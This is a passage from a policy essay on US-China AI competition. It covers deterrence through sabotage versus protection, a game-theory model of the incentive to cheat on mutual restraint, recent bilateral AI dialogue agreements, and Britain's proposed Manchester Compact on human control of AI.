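The choice between protection and exposure depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. Mazarr, who argues for protection, assumes gradual progress. Mueller, writing in 2025, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. On those assumptions, states have time to build defences, and no single breakthrough is worth a war.

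| Pace of progress | Hardening and dispersal | Exposure to sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Many years, with rivals close behind | There is time to build defences | Mainly creates targets for mistaken attacks |
| Months to a few years, with one state pulling ahead | Defences may be unfinished, and any that are ready also shield a bid | Most useful, because rivals have time to notice a bid and stop it |
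| Days or weeks | Too late to start | Too late to use |

In the fastest case, only something already installed, such as a joint off-switch, could make a difference.

Mazarr concedes that his conclusion could change if a single profound threshold made one side face strategic defeat. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes it less safe to assume a long, comfortable transition, though it does not show that such a threshold exists. Progress that matters militarily could still be slow, because building factories and testing weapons takes time even if research is fast.

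A government that cannot predict the pace of AI progress has to decide which mistake would be worse. Favouring protection everywhere may leave it no way to stop a rival's bid if progress is sudden, while favouring exposure risks a war over a danger that did not exist if progress is gradual. Frelinger and Mueller present their strategy as suitable however AI develops. That is plausible as advice on national survival, but protecting the leader's project gives other states no assurance of a share if one country pulls ahead.

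### Whether restraint enforces itself

States would not need exposure or threats if holding back were already in their interest. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether such restraint needs enforcement depends on what one state could gain by racing while the other holds back.

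An essay in Fortune (2026) compares AI competition to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If both hunt the stag, neither gains by leaving, so their cooperation needs no enforcement. But if each expects the other to hunt rabbits, both will. In the essay, catching the stag partly represents avoiding shared mistakes, such as an escalating conflict that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. An article on China-US Focus instead describes China and the United States as caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

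The payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* show where the line falls if states receive them every year: 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for a race, and 4 for racing alone. Suppose each year counts for nine tenths as much as the year before. Lasting restraint is then worth 30 to each state. A state that cheats gets 4 in the first year. With probability w, its head start becomes a permanent lead and it keeps getting 4. Otherwise its rival catches up, and both race from then on. Cheating is therefore worth

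4 + 9[4w + 2(1 − w)] = 22 + 18w

which exceeds 30 when w is above 0.44.

Below that threshold, the prospect of losing future cooperation is enough to deter both sides from cheating. Above it, deterrence requires a further penalty. If a head start were certain to become permanent, cheating would be worth 40. To deter it, an attack that took everything from the cheater would need a better than one-in-four chance of success. The LessWrong essay's estimate of more than 50 per cent for a decisive advantage would put w above the threshold if a head start reliably led to sole possession of superintelligence.

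Shared danger can remove the temptation to cheat. Miles Brundage argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition already makes AI companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. If the danger takes 1.5 a year from a racing state, as in the earlier variant of the game, even a permanent lead is worth only 25, less than restraint is worth. Neither state then needs a threat to stop it from cheating, but each still needs to know that the other is holding back.

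Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, treats this confidence as the condition for restraint and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust. Martin and Kelly, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Verification may be enough if the main obstacle is suspicion, but if it is how much a state could gain by cheating, somebody must also penalize cheating enough to outweigh the gain.

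Both governments publicly emphasise the rewards of winning in AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Leaders may exaggerate in public, but a government that believed its own rhetoric would be tempted to cheat even if Martin and Kelly were right about its true interests.

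Economic pressure, such as withholding chips, could replace sabotage as the penalty for cheating. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual deal. Economic pressure would be less likely than a threat of missiles to start a war or void the resulting treaty. But it restrains only the country that needs the chips, so it could hold China to an agreement without stopping an American leader from breaking one.

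### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official diplomacy has so far produced arrangements for talking. After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

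Lonergan quotes the American account, which calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term. Lonergan describes the arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The arrangements do not restrain either country's AI development or include verification or enforcement.

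These published accounts contain no official American or Chinese threat to attack the other's AI projects, and no promise to leave them alone. The governments have therefore publicly adopted neither the red lines that MAIM needs nor the pledge that Mazarr proposes. The new dialogue could discuss either, but its published aims are more modest. In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

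An incident channel could make false alarms less dangerous. In the earlier example, only 30 per cent of alarms signalled a real bid for dominance. If innocent states could use the channel to clear up half of the false alarms, 46 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. But a state making a bid could use the same channel to lie. If such lies explained away half of the real alarms as well, the share would still be 30 per cent and the rival would miss more bids. The channel is much more useful if a government can support its explanation with evidence that a dishonest one could not produce.

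Shortly before the next summit, public statements had still not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both countries kept to this, it would rule out fully automatic retaliation, but it would do less to prevent mistakes. Humans were involved when the US military prepared to intercept the Chinese ship, and they still came close to boarding it because of a chatbot's error.

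### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes to reach a wider agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026).

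The compact is aimed mainly at the loss of human control, which Britain has technical reasons to worry about. The country's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the compact led other governments to take this danger more seriously, it could strengthen the case for restraint without threatening anyone. It would also include middle powers in talks that the United States and China have otherwise held between themselves.

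A state could satisfy all three of the compact's announced requirements and still dominate the others, because a superintelligence under firm human control may be under the control of one government. Incident reports and independent checks might reveal a dangerous project sooner, but they would not entitle anyone else to a share in it. The G20 also cannot enforce its declarations.

American support is doubtful. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Those positions are consistent with the United States being ahead in AI, since common rules would hold back the leading country more. Britain could still assemble a compact among other countries, but a compact without the United States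 would not bind the state most likely to be asked to share power.
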